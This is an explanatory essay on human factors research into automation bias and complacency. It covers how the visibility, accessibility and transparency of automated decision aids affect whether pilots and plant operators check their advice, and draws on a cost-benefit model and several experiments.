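# How the visibility and transparency of automated aids affect whether operators check them

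## What operators can see of an automated aid

A decision aid gives an operator information, a diagnosis or a recommendation and leaves the decision to the operator. Pilots, air traffic controllers, plant operators and doctors use such aids, which are usually right. When an aid is wrong, operators can catch the error by comparing its output with other information before acting. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have long asked when operators make that comparison. It depends partly on how much of the aid's workings the display shows and how easily operators can get at the data behind the advice.

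In an invented example, an airliner's destination closes while the flight is in cruise. An aid on the flight deck ranks the alternatives and recommends diverting to Northfield. The aid used a two-hour-old forecast, but fog has since settled on Northfield's runway, and a new weather report gives visibility too low for a landing. The aid makes the same mistake in three versions of the flight deck, which differ in whether and where the crew can see that report. In the first, it is on the same screen as the recommendation. In the second, it is on another page, which the crew opens with a button marked "weather". In the third, the crew has no way to get it.

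Pilots who check the recommendation against the report before they turn are doing a *verification*, or cross-check, and the report is their *verification information*. Pilots who head for Northfield because the aid ranked it first make a *commission error*, which means following automated advice that is wrong. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the aid gave no warning. For example, if the crew had picked Northfield themselves and relied on the aid to warn them of worsening weather, they could have missed the fog when no warning came.

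Both errors can come from *automation bias*. A NASA review of flight-deck aids, *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I* (Mosier, Fischer and colleagues, 2017), describes it as a flawed way of deciding, in which people use automated information as a substitute for seeking and weighing information themselves. The term refers to how a crew decides, so a biased crew can still land safely. An unchecked turn towards Northfield would have been just as careless if the fog had stayed away, but it would have gone unnoticed. *Complacency* is the corresponding fault in monitoring, in which people watch an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant.

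*Over-reliance* is a narrower term than commission error and means accepting wrong advice that an adequate check would have exposed. The crew with no weather report on board follow wrong advice but do not over-rely on the aid, because no check available to them would have revealed the fog, and the fault lies with whoever designed the flight deck.

In a simulator study that Mosier and colleagues recount, every pilot shut down a working engine in response to a false fire alert that no other instrument supported. The grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* is closer to an omission error. In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on why people rely on machines, Lee and See (2004) describe how the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

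Researchers define automation bias differently. Mosier and colleagues attribute both omission and commission errors to it. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, tie the bias to incorrect advice and treat missing advice as a separate kind of error. One laboratory's rate of automation bias may therefore include silent failures that another would classify separately, so anyone comparing two rates has to check which errors each includes.

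### Attention as the common thread

Researchers originally studied complacency and automation bias separately. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that they overlap and that attention is central to both.

Researchers have found complacency under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated task for the operator's attention. Lee and See describe the experiments behind this finding. In Thackray and Touchstone (1989), participants who only had to monitor the automation caught almost all of its failures. When Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) combined highly reliable automation with other tasks, participants detected fewer failures. To test whether this result depended on using novices or on unrealistically frequent failures, Parasuraman's group repeated the work with highly experienced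 pilots, and then with infrequent faults, and found the same pattern.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept that automation bias is a mental shortcut of the kind psychologists study in ordinary decision making, but their analysis suggests that it also depends on attentional processes much like those in complacency. In the Northfield case, for example, a pilot who takes the recommendation as settled has no reason to attend to the weather page, especially while flying the aircraft and talking to controllers. The mental shortcut and the lapse in attention are therefore the same event.

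Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review found complacency and automation bias in both naive and expert participants. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals. These findings cover only the kinds of training that experimenters had tried by then, but they give a reason to look at the equipment. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the errors arise from an interaction of personal, situational and automation-related characteristics, and the display is one of these factors that a designer can change directly.

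Operators can evidently fail to examine an indication even when it is in the middle of their view. The attentional account might suggest an easy fix, which is to put whatever needs watching where the operator is already looking. Singh and colleagues (1997) tried something close to this by moving the monitoring task to a more central position. According to Mosier and colleagues, the move did not eliminate complacency-related errors, though it may have reduced them.

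### Understandability, accessibility and layout

The vocabulary for what a display reveals comes largely from flight-deck research. Mosier and colleagues, following experiments by Dorneich and colleagues (2015), define *automation visibility* as an aid's transparency together with the feedback it provides on its sources and functioning. They also consider whether information is on a primary display, a secondary display or an electronic flight bag (a portable device that holds charts and manuals), and whether it is on the surface or "layered or hidden".

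That passage touches on several properties which writers on automation often run together, and which a designer can vary one at a time.

*Understandability* is whether the operator can tell how the aid produced its output. A line under the Northfield recommendation reading "ranked by distance, runway length and the 14:00 forecast" would do much to explain the recommendation. *Accessibility* is whether the operator can reach the data needed to check the output, and at what *access cost* in time, actions and mental effort. *Layout* is where those data appear. In surface presentation they are on the display the operator already has in view, while in layered presentation the operator has to click or go through a menu, page or link to see them.

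Mosier and colleagues treat the contrast between surface and layers as an instance of accessibility. Layered data does tend to be less accessible, because a layer adds at least one action, but this is not always so. Opening a weather report behind a single well-marked button takes a second or two. Finding data on the surface can take far longer if, as in some displays that Mosier and colleagues criticise, related items are scattered across several screens or the clutter is so heavy that a pilot struggles to pick out the relevant one. Counting clicks therefore measures only part of the effort needed to reach information.

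An automated aid can be hard to understand even when the crucial figure is in plain view. Mosier and colleagues cite the Airbus A320 accident near Strasbourg, in which the pilots flew a descent of 3,300 feet per minute into a mountain. The crew would set a flight path angle of −3.3 degrees in one mode of the autoflight system and a descent rate of −3,300 feet per minute in another. The two cockpit set-ups looked very much alike, so the pilots could not readily tell what the setting meant in the mode they were in.

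The opposite failure is also possible. Suppose the Northfield aid lists every factor in its ranking and the weight of each, but does not show current weather. The crew can fully understand the recommendation but cannot discover that it is wrong, although the time stamp on the forecast might make them suspicious. Knowing how an aid produces its recommendations helps an operator guess where it may fail, but to confirm that it has failed, the operator usually needs some fact about the world that the aid missed or got wrong.

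Definitions of transparency differ in what they cover. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), a study in a full-scope nuclear power plant simulator, presents transparency as the long-held design principle that operators should be able to observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities or effects directly in the interface. The word "directly" makes layout part of the definition, since operators can hardly observe a fact directly if it is behind two menus. The list includes only facts about the automation, not facts about its surroundings, such as fog on a runway.

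Lee and See sort the information that supports trust in automation into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it). Process is closest to transparency, and Lee and See liken it to what Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who wrote early on about human trust in machines, called "understandability". Automation visibility is a broader idea because it includes feedback on the aid's sources. But Mosier and colleagues also introduce visibility as a key determinant of whether pilots will *trust* an aid. Neither scheme centres on whether an operator can catch a particular wrong recommendation, so evidence gathered under either may concern little besides trust.

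A display alone does not make an aid understandable. In 1996, Charles Billings urged airlines to teach pilots how aircraft automation works as well as how to operate it. He argued that a subtle failure is much harder to spot for a pilot who lacks an adequate internal model of how the computer behaves when it works properly. The line about the 14:00 forecast helps only a pilot who knows that the aid does not update its ranking when new weather comes in.

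Designers also leave information out because cockpit screens are small and few, and every added item takes attention to read. Decision support systems often present only what someone has judged necessary. Mosier and colleagues point out that this makes it difficult for pilots to assess whether the aid's judgment is accurate and its decision adequate. The aid has already processed the data into a conclusion, so the pilot can no longer see whether the data are consistent with each other.

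### Trust, checking and detection

A change to a display can make operators trust an aid more, check it more, or catch more of its mistakes. These outcomes are separate, so a study that measures only one does not show whether the display changed the others.

Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and they treat reliance as behaviour. They link the two through a sequence borrowed from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to action if circumstances permit. Circumstances often prevent the action. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to engage it, or may think that engaging it would take more effort than it is worth. Likewise, an operator may distrust a recommendation but accept it because there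 is no time to look into it.

Researchers measure trust with rating scales, and good ones capture more than general liking. Lee and Moray (1992) had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant and rate their trust in it on separate scales. Changes in the system's performance mainly affected ratings on the performance scale, while the presence of a fault most affected ratings on the process scale. Ratings can also show *overtrust*, trust beyond what the system can do, if the experimenter knows the system's true capability. However, they cannot show whether operators checked the aid.

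Experimenters measure checking by recording what operators do. If the display keeps its data behind buttons, a log shows what share of the relevant items each person opened and how long each item stayed open. If all the data is already visible, researchers track eye movements instead. Sometimes they have to infer checking from speed. In simulations by Dixon and Wickens, participants managed uninhabited aircraft with the help of an imperfect alarm. Those whose system mostly missed failures responded to alarms faster than those whose system gave many false alarms, which suggests that the faster group was not verifying the alarms. Speed is weaker evidence than a log because people can be quick for other reasons.

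Safety ultimately depends on *detection*, which is measured by *correct rejection*, or refusing advice that is wrong. Checking makes detection more likely but does not guarantee it. Manzey and colleagues (2008) timed how long participants looked at the verification information when an aid failed. Participants who avoided the commission error looked longer than those who made it, but some who made it had also looked, apparently without taking in the information.

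Trust scores are a poor substitute for counting the failures operators detect, because studies disagree on how the two are related. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) found that higher trust went with poorer monitoring. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), however, used a questionnaire meant to identify people prone to complacency, and found that when the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 per cent of its failures and low scorers 18.7 per cent. The questionnaire measured a general tendency to trust automation rather than trust in the particular machine, which may explain the conflict. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that people inclined to trust may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do.

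How often operators agree with an aid is a poor measure of whether they check it. For example, an aid might give 100 recommendations, 90 of them sound. One operator accepts all 90 sound recommendations and 5 of the 10 bad ones. Another accepts 85 of the sound ones and all 10 bad ones. Both agree with the aid 95 times, but the first rejects five bad recommendations, while the second rejects five sound ones. An operator who checked everything and never erred would still agree 90 times, because 90 of the recommendations are sound.

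Even an operator who agrees with *wrong* advice may have weighed the evidence and independently reached the same mistaken conclusion, in which case the aid did no harm. Researchers can settle this only by finding out how often people make the same error without the aid. Mosier and colleagues cite studies that made this comparison. In them, pilots were less likely to detect engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers less likely to detect conflicts between aircraft, with automated support than when they did the same tasks by hand.

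## When checking an aid's output is worth the effort

An operator who verified every recommendation would catch more of the bad ones. But checking takes time and attention from other work, and a hasty check can lead the operator to throw out good advice. Whether a given check is worth making depends on six quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong.
- *d* is the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one.
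- *L* is the loss from accepting wrong advice.
- *f* is the chance that a check wrongly overturns good advice.
- *M* is the loss from rejecting good advice.
- *c* is the cost of the check, in the same units as the two losses.

An operator who accepts the advice unchecked loses p·L on average. One who checks loses p·(1 − d)·L through errors that the check misses, (1 − p)·f·M through good advice wrongly rejected, and c for the check itself. Subtracting the second total from the first shows that checking pays when

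p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·M > c

The left-hand side is the value of the check before subtracting c. As an illustration, suppose that for the Northfield recommendation p = 0.05, d = 0.8 and f = 0.02, with L = 100, M = 50 and c = 2 in arbitrary units. The value of checking is then 4 − 0.95 = 3.05, which exceeds c, so the crew should open the weather page even though the aid is right 95 per cent of the time.

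A designer can change that answer in several ways without making the aid any more or less accurate.

| Change to the display | Value of a check, as the crew sees it | Cost | Does the crew check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.05 | 2 | Yes |
| Weather data moved to a deeper menu | 3.05 | 4 | No |
| Persuasive explanation lowers the believed p to 0.02 | 0.62 | 2 | No |
| Explanation raises d to 1 | 4.05 | 2 | Yes |
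| Explanation lowers the believed p to 0.02 and raises d to 1 | 1.02 | 2 | No |

When the data are in a deeper menu, the crew are right to skip the check, because it takes more effort than it is worth. The persuasive explanation leads them to skip a check they should make. The aid still errs 5 per cent of the time, so the check is worth 3.05 units and would take 2 units of effort. In both cases the average loss is 1.05 units per recommendation compared with the original display. An investigator who looked only at the crew's behaviour could not tell the two cases apart.

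Transparency can therefore increase or decrease checking. An explanation that helps the crew find errors makes a check more valuable, but if it also makes the aid seem more dependable, the crew may never use it to look for them. An explanation can also raise the crew's estimate of p, as the time stamp on the Northfield forecast might.

### A test with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested an account of this kind. Earlier experiments had mostly found that explanations did not stop people accepting an AI's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that reading the explanations in those experiments had been about as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients, but people still had to guess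 the calories in each and add them up.

Participants recruited online had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people had managed unaided in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, so they could check it only by solving the maze. Others also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall, so they could check the suggestion by tracing the path. This saves a great deal of work in a large maze but almost none in a small one.

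The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of wrong suggestions that participants accepted. The differences below are on the scale of their statistical model, not in percentage points. A positive number means more over-reliance in the first condition named. The researchers counted a difference as notable if its 95 per cent credible interval excluded zero.

| Maze | Comparison | Difference (95% interval) |
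|---|---|---|
| Easy (10 × 10) | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| Medium (25 × 25) | No explanation vs highlighted path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Hard (50 × 50) | No explanation vs highlighted path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Medium | Written path vs highlighted path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Hard | Written path vs highlighted path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Hard | Bonus of 1 cent vs 50 cents per maze | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

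The first three rows come from a study of 340 people. Explanations reduced over-reliance only in the hard maze, where they saved the most work. The researchers had also expected a reduction in the medium maze but did not find one, so the account was right about the direction of the effect but not about how hard the maze had to be for it to appear.

A second study, with 170 more people, tested the written path. They read the AI's route as a list of steps ("left, up, right") beside the maze and had to trace it themselves. This explanation gave the same route as the highlighting, but it did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. This is probably the most useful result of the series for a designer, because it shows the effect of changing how much work an explanation takes to use while keeping its content the same.

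A smaller exploratory study tried to make errors obvious by colouring the AI's path blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. However, the experimenters knew where each path went wrong, and an aid that could mark its own errors this exactly could correct them instead.

The bonus comparison, with 114 participants, tested the benefit side of the account. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them more. In the last study, 76 people chose between solving a maze with the suggestion alone for 100 credits or with an explanation for fewer credits. The researchers kept adjusting the lower payment to find how much each person would give up for the explanation. Participants valued highlighting about 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 credits more than written directions.

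Across the five studies, which had 731 participants, the results fit the idea that people check more when checking is easy and correct answers are rewarded. However, the study conditions favoured checking. The AI was wrong one time in five, far more often than a pilot would expect of a flight-deck aid. Participants could also use the highlighted path to prove a suggestion right or wrong, whereas many explanations of real AI systems only mark the words or parts of an image that most influenced the output. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that small changes to the interface, such as a progress bar or a name for the AI, affected the results of their preliminary studies.

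### Newer experiments on explanations and stakes

Not every kind of explanation has shown this benefit. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants who received AI advice with an explanation in ordinary language followed correct advice more often than those who saw no explanation (74.6 per cent of the time against 69.9). But they were no better at overriding wrong advice (37.7 per cent against 40.0, a difference well within chance). This resembles the result for written directions, although the experiment did not repeat the maze task. A written explanation may give people reasons to agree with but no quick way to test them.

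*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes an experiment that tested the effects of several features of language models' answers separately. Explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Over-reliance was lower when answers cited sources or when wrong explanations contained inconsistencies. The review concludes that cues that make an answer easier to check work differently from cues that make it look authoritative or complete. In the formula, the first kind of cue reduces c and the second reduces the believed p.

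The clearest challenge concerns the benefit of checking. Experimenters can raise the stakes by changing the risk attached to a decision, as Loft and colleagues did in a simulated uninhabited-vehicle task, or by paying more for accuracy. Johnson (2025) did both in *Raising the Stakes*. Fifty-two online participants diagnosed an invented bone disease in pictures of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right in 28 of 40 cases. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could earn a £1.50 bonus. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose a £4.50 bonus if their accuracy fell below 90 per cent.

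The group with more at stake took longer over each diagnosis but accepted more of the AI's wrong ones. In the low-stakes group, each standard deviation of extra time went with roughly triple the odds that people who had been right on their own would keep their answer when the AI contradicted it. This advantage disappeared in the high-stakes group. Johnson describes these participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took, but his estimates suggest only that extra time stopped helping, because the interaction between time and stakes (an odds ratio of 0.32) almost exactly cancels the benefit of time (3.09).

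The formula can explain part of this result. A bonus for accuracy increases the loss from rejecting good advice as well as from accepting bad advice, so L and M rise together. Higher stakes make a check more valuable if it is decisive, as in a maze, but can favour deferring to the aid if the operator is likely to misread the evidence, so that d is low and f is high. Johnson suggests something similar, that the creatures were hard enough to leave people unsure of their own judgment. But a simple account of effort does not easily explain the extra deliberation, since participants put in more effort and gained nothing from it. Raising the stakes may do little unless the display also gives operators a check they can carry out well.

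### How much checking is enough

The formula also bears on an older dispute about complacency. According to Mosier and colleagues, Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) argued that people should monitor a system only at a rate consistent with its reliability. On this view, an operator who seldom checks a machine that seldom fails is well calibrated, and it is unfair to call that operator complacent. Moray and Inagaki, quoted in Aerossurance's accident investigation article *Complacency*, object that to call behaviour complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". Even an operator who checked every instrument at the best possible rate would miss some failures that occurred between checks, so a missed failure does not prove that the monitoring was poor.

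The illustrative numbers give some support to their argument. With the original display, checking stops being worthwhile once p falls below about 0.037. If the aid erred once in a thousand recommendations, the value of a check would be 0.08 − 1.00, or about −0.92. Even a check that took no effort would then do harm on average, because the crew would wrongly reject good advice about 25 times as often as they caught bad advice.

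Mosier and colleagues find the argument reasonable but reply that, because aircraft automation is extremely reliable, following it would result in almost no monitoring. In the formula, the value of a check depends on the potential loss as well as the aid's reliability. If the loss from a wrong diversion were 10,000 units rather than 100, a check on the same aid would be worth about 7 units, and the crew should make it. A pilot may therefore still have good reason to check an aid that almost never fails when a failure could destroy the aircraft.

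An average error rate also doesn't show when an aid is most likely to be wrong. An aid that errs once in a thousand recommendations overall might err far more often when the weather is changing quickly and its forecast is old. A crew who checked at a rate based on the average would check too little in those conditions and more than they needed to the rest of the time. They would also struggle to notice if the aid became less reliable, since checking is one of the main ways to find out. Moray and his colleagues are right that rare checking can be good practice, but operators can only match their checking to an aid's reliability if they can tell when that reliability has changed.

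*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* reaches a different answer about the best rate of checking. It describes a cost function for how people divide their attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. In this model, the best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, which conflicts with the idea that operators should look less often at a reliable machine. However, the model concerns attention spread over several continuing tasks, while the formula concerns one recommendation at a time. When the researchers applied the model to earlier data, people with constant, highly reliable automation showed more "expensive" monitoring. An advantage of the model is that it can be used to assess complacency by how people monitor rather than by whether they happened to miss a failure.

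### What the formula leaves out

Operators do not know p, so they have to estimate it from experience, which they do with some skill. Mosier and colleagues cite an experiment by Sanchez and colleagues (2014) in which people whose alarm system often missed problems stopped relying on its silence but always believed its alarms. People whose system gave many false alarms doubted the alarms but trusted the silence. Both groups had, in effect, made separate estimates for alarms and for silence.

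These estimates can also go wrong in predictable ways. Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark (2013) found that the reliability of one gauge affected trust in the whole system, so a fault in one part may lead operators to doubt another that works perfectly. Madhavan and Wiegmann found that an aid's errors reduced trust when the task looked easy to the human but not when it looked difficult. Operators may therefore forgive errors on hard cases, where they most need an independent check. Having a ready answer may also discourage checking. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which people answering medical questions fact-checked less and performed worse when they had access to AI.

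The formula also assumes that operators decide whether to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues call over-reliance a strategic choice, but they also write that people weigh costs and benefits subconsciously, and their results could have occurred without any weighing. A blue line running through a wall may simply catch the eye. On the attentional account in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a busy pilot may fail to check without ever having considered it. The formula could cover this case if a heavy workload raises c, but researchers would need evidence of the higher cost besides the missed check itself. Otherwise the formula would fit any behaviour and explain none of it. The study that priced explanations in credits is valuable because it measured what people would give up for an easier task separately from how often they over-relied.

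Operators also learn from each other whether checking is normal. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulates a group in which seeing others use AI output unchecked encourages people to do the same. Making verification easier did not by itself reduce the simulated harm from over-reliance, because people were still influenced by others who skipped it. Making verification highly visible to others led nearly everyone in the simulation to verify. The study had no human participants, so its result is a hypothesis about groups rather than evidence of how a flight crew or hospital ward behaves. It does suggest that a well-placed weather button could fail if a new first officer never sees the captain press it.

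## How cross-checking is skipped or fails

An easy check can still fail. In several experiments, operators followed an aid even though accurate instruments, in view or one click away, contradicted it.

### Wrong prompts beside accurate gauges

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for what appears to be the same experiment.

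Eighty students each worked at a screen with four panels. In one panel they used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, which took most of their attention. Another showed gauges whose pointers sometimes strayed into a red zone, and a third showed a map on which the aircraft passed waypoints. The students had to press a particular button for each of these events. For half of them, the fourth panel showed messages from a monitoring aid, which announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told this group that the aid could miss events or give faulty prompts, but that all the other instruments were always accurate.

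Of the 100 events in a session, the aid announced 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong prompt for six.

| Average per participant | With aid | Without aid |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong prompts followed (of 6) | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Unannounced events missed (of 6) | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct responses to all events (of 100) | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Participants therefore followed about 65 per cent of the wrong prompts. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one followed none. They also missed 41 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. (Skitka gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65 per cent in her discussion, but her average implies 59 per cent.) The aid still improved performance overall, because it was usually right and students often made mistakes without it.

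Difficulty reaching the gauges and map cannot explain these errors, since both were on the same screen as the prompts. Overestimating the aid's accuracy cannot explain them either, since its prompts were right 94 per cent of the time and participants guessed about 82 per cent on average. Those who followed more wrong prompts were more likely to say that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map.

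Skitka then tested whether people follow the computer even when they know the gauges contradict it. She asked 70 students to imagine flying an airliner whose computer reports a fire in engine 1 while the gauges show engine 2 failing. After making sure they understood the conflict, she gave them 18 versions that varied the stated reliability of each source and the distance to the nearest airport. The students followed whichever source was more reliable. When the two were equally reliable, they showed no significant preference for the computer. Other students who faced similar conflicts in a car and a nuclear power plant also showed no overall preference for the computer.

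Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had failed to consult the gauges, rather than consulting them and discounting the readings. This inference is indirect. The students in the scenarios had nothing else to do and were told explicitly about the conflict. The flight experiment also did not measure where participants looked, so some may have glanced at a gauge without registering its reading.

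In the car and power-plant scenarios, participants did tend to favour whichever source recommended acting, even when it was the less reliable one, especially if acting carried little danger or failing to act carried a lot. False alarms usually call for action, so some commission errors may come from a preference for acting rather than from deference to a machine.

### The engine fire that pilots remembered

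In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied professional pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays. A false fire alert on the screen that reports engine faults led every pilot to shut down a working engine, even though no other cockpit indicator supported the alert.

When the pilots explained their decisions afterwards, they tended to "remember" other signs of fire that had never appeared. The researchers called this *phantom memory*. The pilots did not describe knowingly acting on the alert alone, though that choice might be defensible, because an airliner can usually fly on with one engine shut down, while a real fire could destroy it.

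Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell found phantom memory again in a 2001 study of flight crews. Mosier and colleagues point out in their 2017 review that the two crews who left the engine running both knew and reported that no other indicator had shown a fire. Two crews are very few, but their accounts suggest that noticing the missing evidence helped them resist the alert. Missing evidence may be hard to notice, because the other indicators stay normal during a false fire alert and nothing on them draws attention.

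The pilots gave their accounts after the event, so the studies cannot show when the false memories formed. A pilot might have misread a normal indicator during the emergency, or filled in the missing evidence later to make sense of the shutdown. Either way, a pilot's sincere statement that other instruments confirmed an alert does not prove that they did.

The 1998 experiment also tested whether holding pilots accountable would make them check more. The experimenters' demands had no significant effect. However, in a later analysis, Mosier and colleagues found that pilots who already felt accountable for how they dealt with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. This link may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

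### What operators opened on a simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology could observe checking more directly because their simulation hid the verification information until the operator clicked on it. The operator supervises a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically controls oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity until a fault occurs, such as a stuck-open valve or a broken sensor. An alarm then comes on, the aid displays a diagnosis, and the operator must decide whether to accept it. Meanwhile, the operator must record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to an icon that appears about twice a minute.

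The operator checks a diagnosis by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then shows its reading for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings would confirm or rule out each diagnosis. Simple faults needed two readings, and harder ones three or four. For the most complex faults, the operator also had to make two adjustments to the system and see how it responded, because the readings alone fitted two possible faults. Each participant's score was the share of these steps they completed before ordering a repair.

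Bahner, Hüper and Manzey introduced this measure in 2008. It is based on what people checked rather than whether they caught the failure, so it partly answers Moray and Inagaki's objection that researchers blame operators for missing signals. In their first experiment using it, 21 per cent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and most of them had not completed the necessary checks.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found a less clear-cut pattern. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand and then gave 42 of them an aid. They told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly before getting one wrong.

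While the aid was right, participants completed 93.5 per cent of the necessary checks. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, which was sensible. They skipped necessary checks mainly where checking took more work, and completion fell from 97.6 per cent for simple faults to 91.1 per cent for the most complex. Some participants had an aid that would carry out the whole repair once they confirmed the diagnosis. On the most complex faults, they skipped more steps than the others did, usually the adjustments. Researchers have also found reduced checking in electronic prescribing.

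Eighteen of the 42 participants followed the wrong diagnosis, although they look conscientious on these figures. The version of the aid made no significant difference. Of the 14 students who worked without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so people with this training could interpret the readings.

Seven of the 18 had left out a necessary check. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed, and those readings contradicted the aid. People who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the data did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept the same pace as when the aid was right.

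### Three routes to a commission error

The 11 participants might have seen the contradiction and believed the aid anyway, or they might not have noticed it. A log can't settle this because it shows only that someone opened a reading, not how they interpreted it. The Berlin team ran a second experiment to find out, which Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported in *Misuse of automation* (2010). Eighty-eight engineering students used the aid until it gave a wrong diagnosis. As soon as each student accepted or rejected that diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the experimenters asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown.

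Eleven students accepted the wrong diagnosis, and their answers revealed three routes to the error:

- **Incomplete checking.** Six students had left out a necessary check.
- **Looking without seeing.** Four had opened all the necessary readings but could not correctly report what they had seen.
- **Discounting.** One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without giving a clear reason.

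Three of the four students who looked at the readings without taking them in said the nitrogen flow had been normal, as they would have expected if the aid's diagnosis had been correct. It was actually much lower. Their mistake resembles phantom memory, except that they had had the contradicting figure open on their screens moments earlier. Ordinary forgetting is an unlikely explanation, since 73 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis could recall everything they had needed to check.

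The exact proportions mean little with so few errors, but there is separate evidence that people can look at an indicator and miss what it shows. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tracked pilots' eyes in a simulator and found that they often failed to grasp a change in the autoflight system's mode even when they had looked at the display that showed it. Finding only one case of discounting also fits Skitka's scenario studies, in which people who clearly understood a conflict did not favour the computer. Discounting may be more common where the evidence is ambiguous, but in the Berlin task the readings clearly contradicted the aid, so a trained operator would have found them hard to explain away.

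Designers who make data easier to access can correct only incomplete checking. Getting every participant to open every necessary reading would have prevented at most seven of the 18 errors in the first Berlin experiment and six of the 11 in the second. The actual number would probably be smaller, because some of the participants who made these errors would have opened the missing reading without taking it in.

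The same limit applies to the Northfield diversion. Moving the weather report onto the main screen helps a crew who would not have opened the weather page, but it does much less for a pilot who expects Northfield to be open and skims past the visibility figure. In the formula for the value of a check, easier access lowers the cost *c*, while inattentive reading lowers *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error. If *d* fell from 0.8 to 0.4 in the original example, the value of checking would drop from 3.05 units to 1.05, below its cost of 2 units. To raise *d*, a designer has to make the contradiction hard to miss, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did by changing the colour of the AI's path where it crossed a wall.

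### Training with an aid that fails

An operator who has seen an aid fail has a reason to read its data more carefully. In the second Berlin experiment, the aid gave half of the 88 students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only two of these 44 (4.5 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 (20.4 per cent) who had never seen the aid fail. Both groups had heard the same warning that the aid was not perfect, so seeing it fail once made students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis than the warning alone did.

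Among students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses before the final test, those who had experienced an early failure also completed more of the necessary checks (97.4 per cent, against 92.0 per cent for the others). Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then slowly recovered, but they kept checking almost everything, so measuring trust alone would have missed the lasting change in behaviour.

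A longer run of correct advice did not produce more errors, though Manzey and colleagues had expected this effect too. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference could easily have arisen by chance.

Failure training may protect people only against the kind of failure they have experienced. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), trained 24 participants on a similar task. Some experienced the aid missing faults altogether, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who experienced the misses became more watchful for missed alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they did not check the aid's diagnoses more carefully or make fewer commission errors. Across the experiment, 75 per cent of participants followed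 a wrong diagnosis. Trainers therefore have to stage the particular failure operators will need to catch, which is difficult when an aid may fail in ways nobody foresaw.

It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. The Berlin sessions took a few hours, whereas a pilot or plant operator may use an aid for years between failures. Two students erred despite an early failure, both after 20 correct diagnoses and none after five, but two cases are too few to show that the benefit was wearing off.

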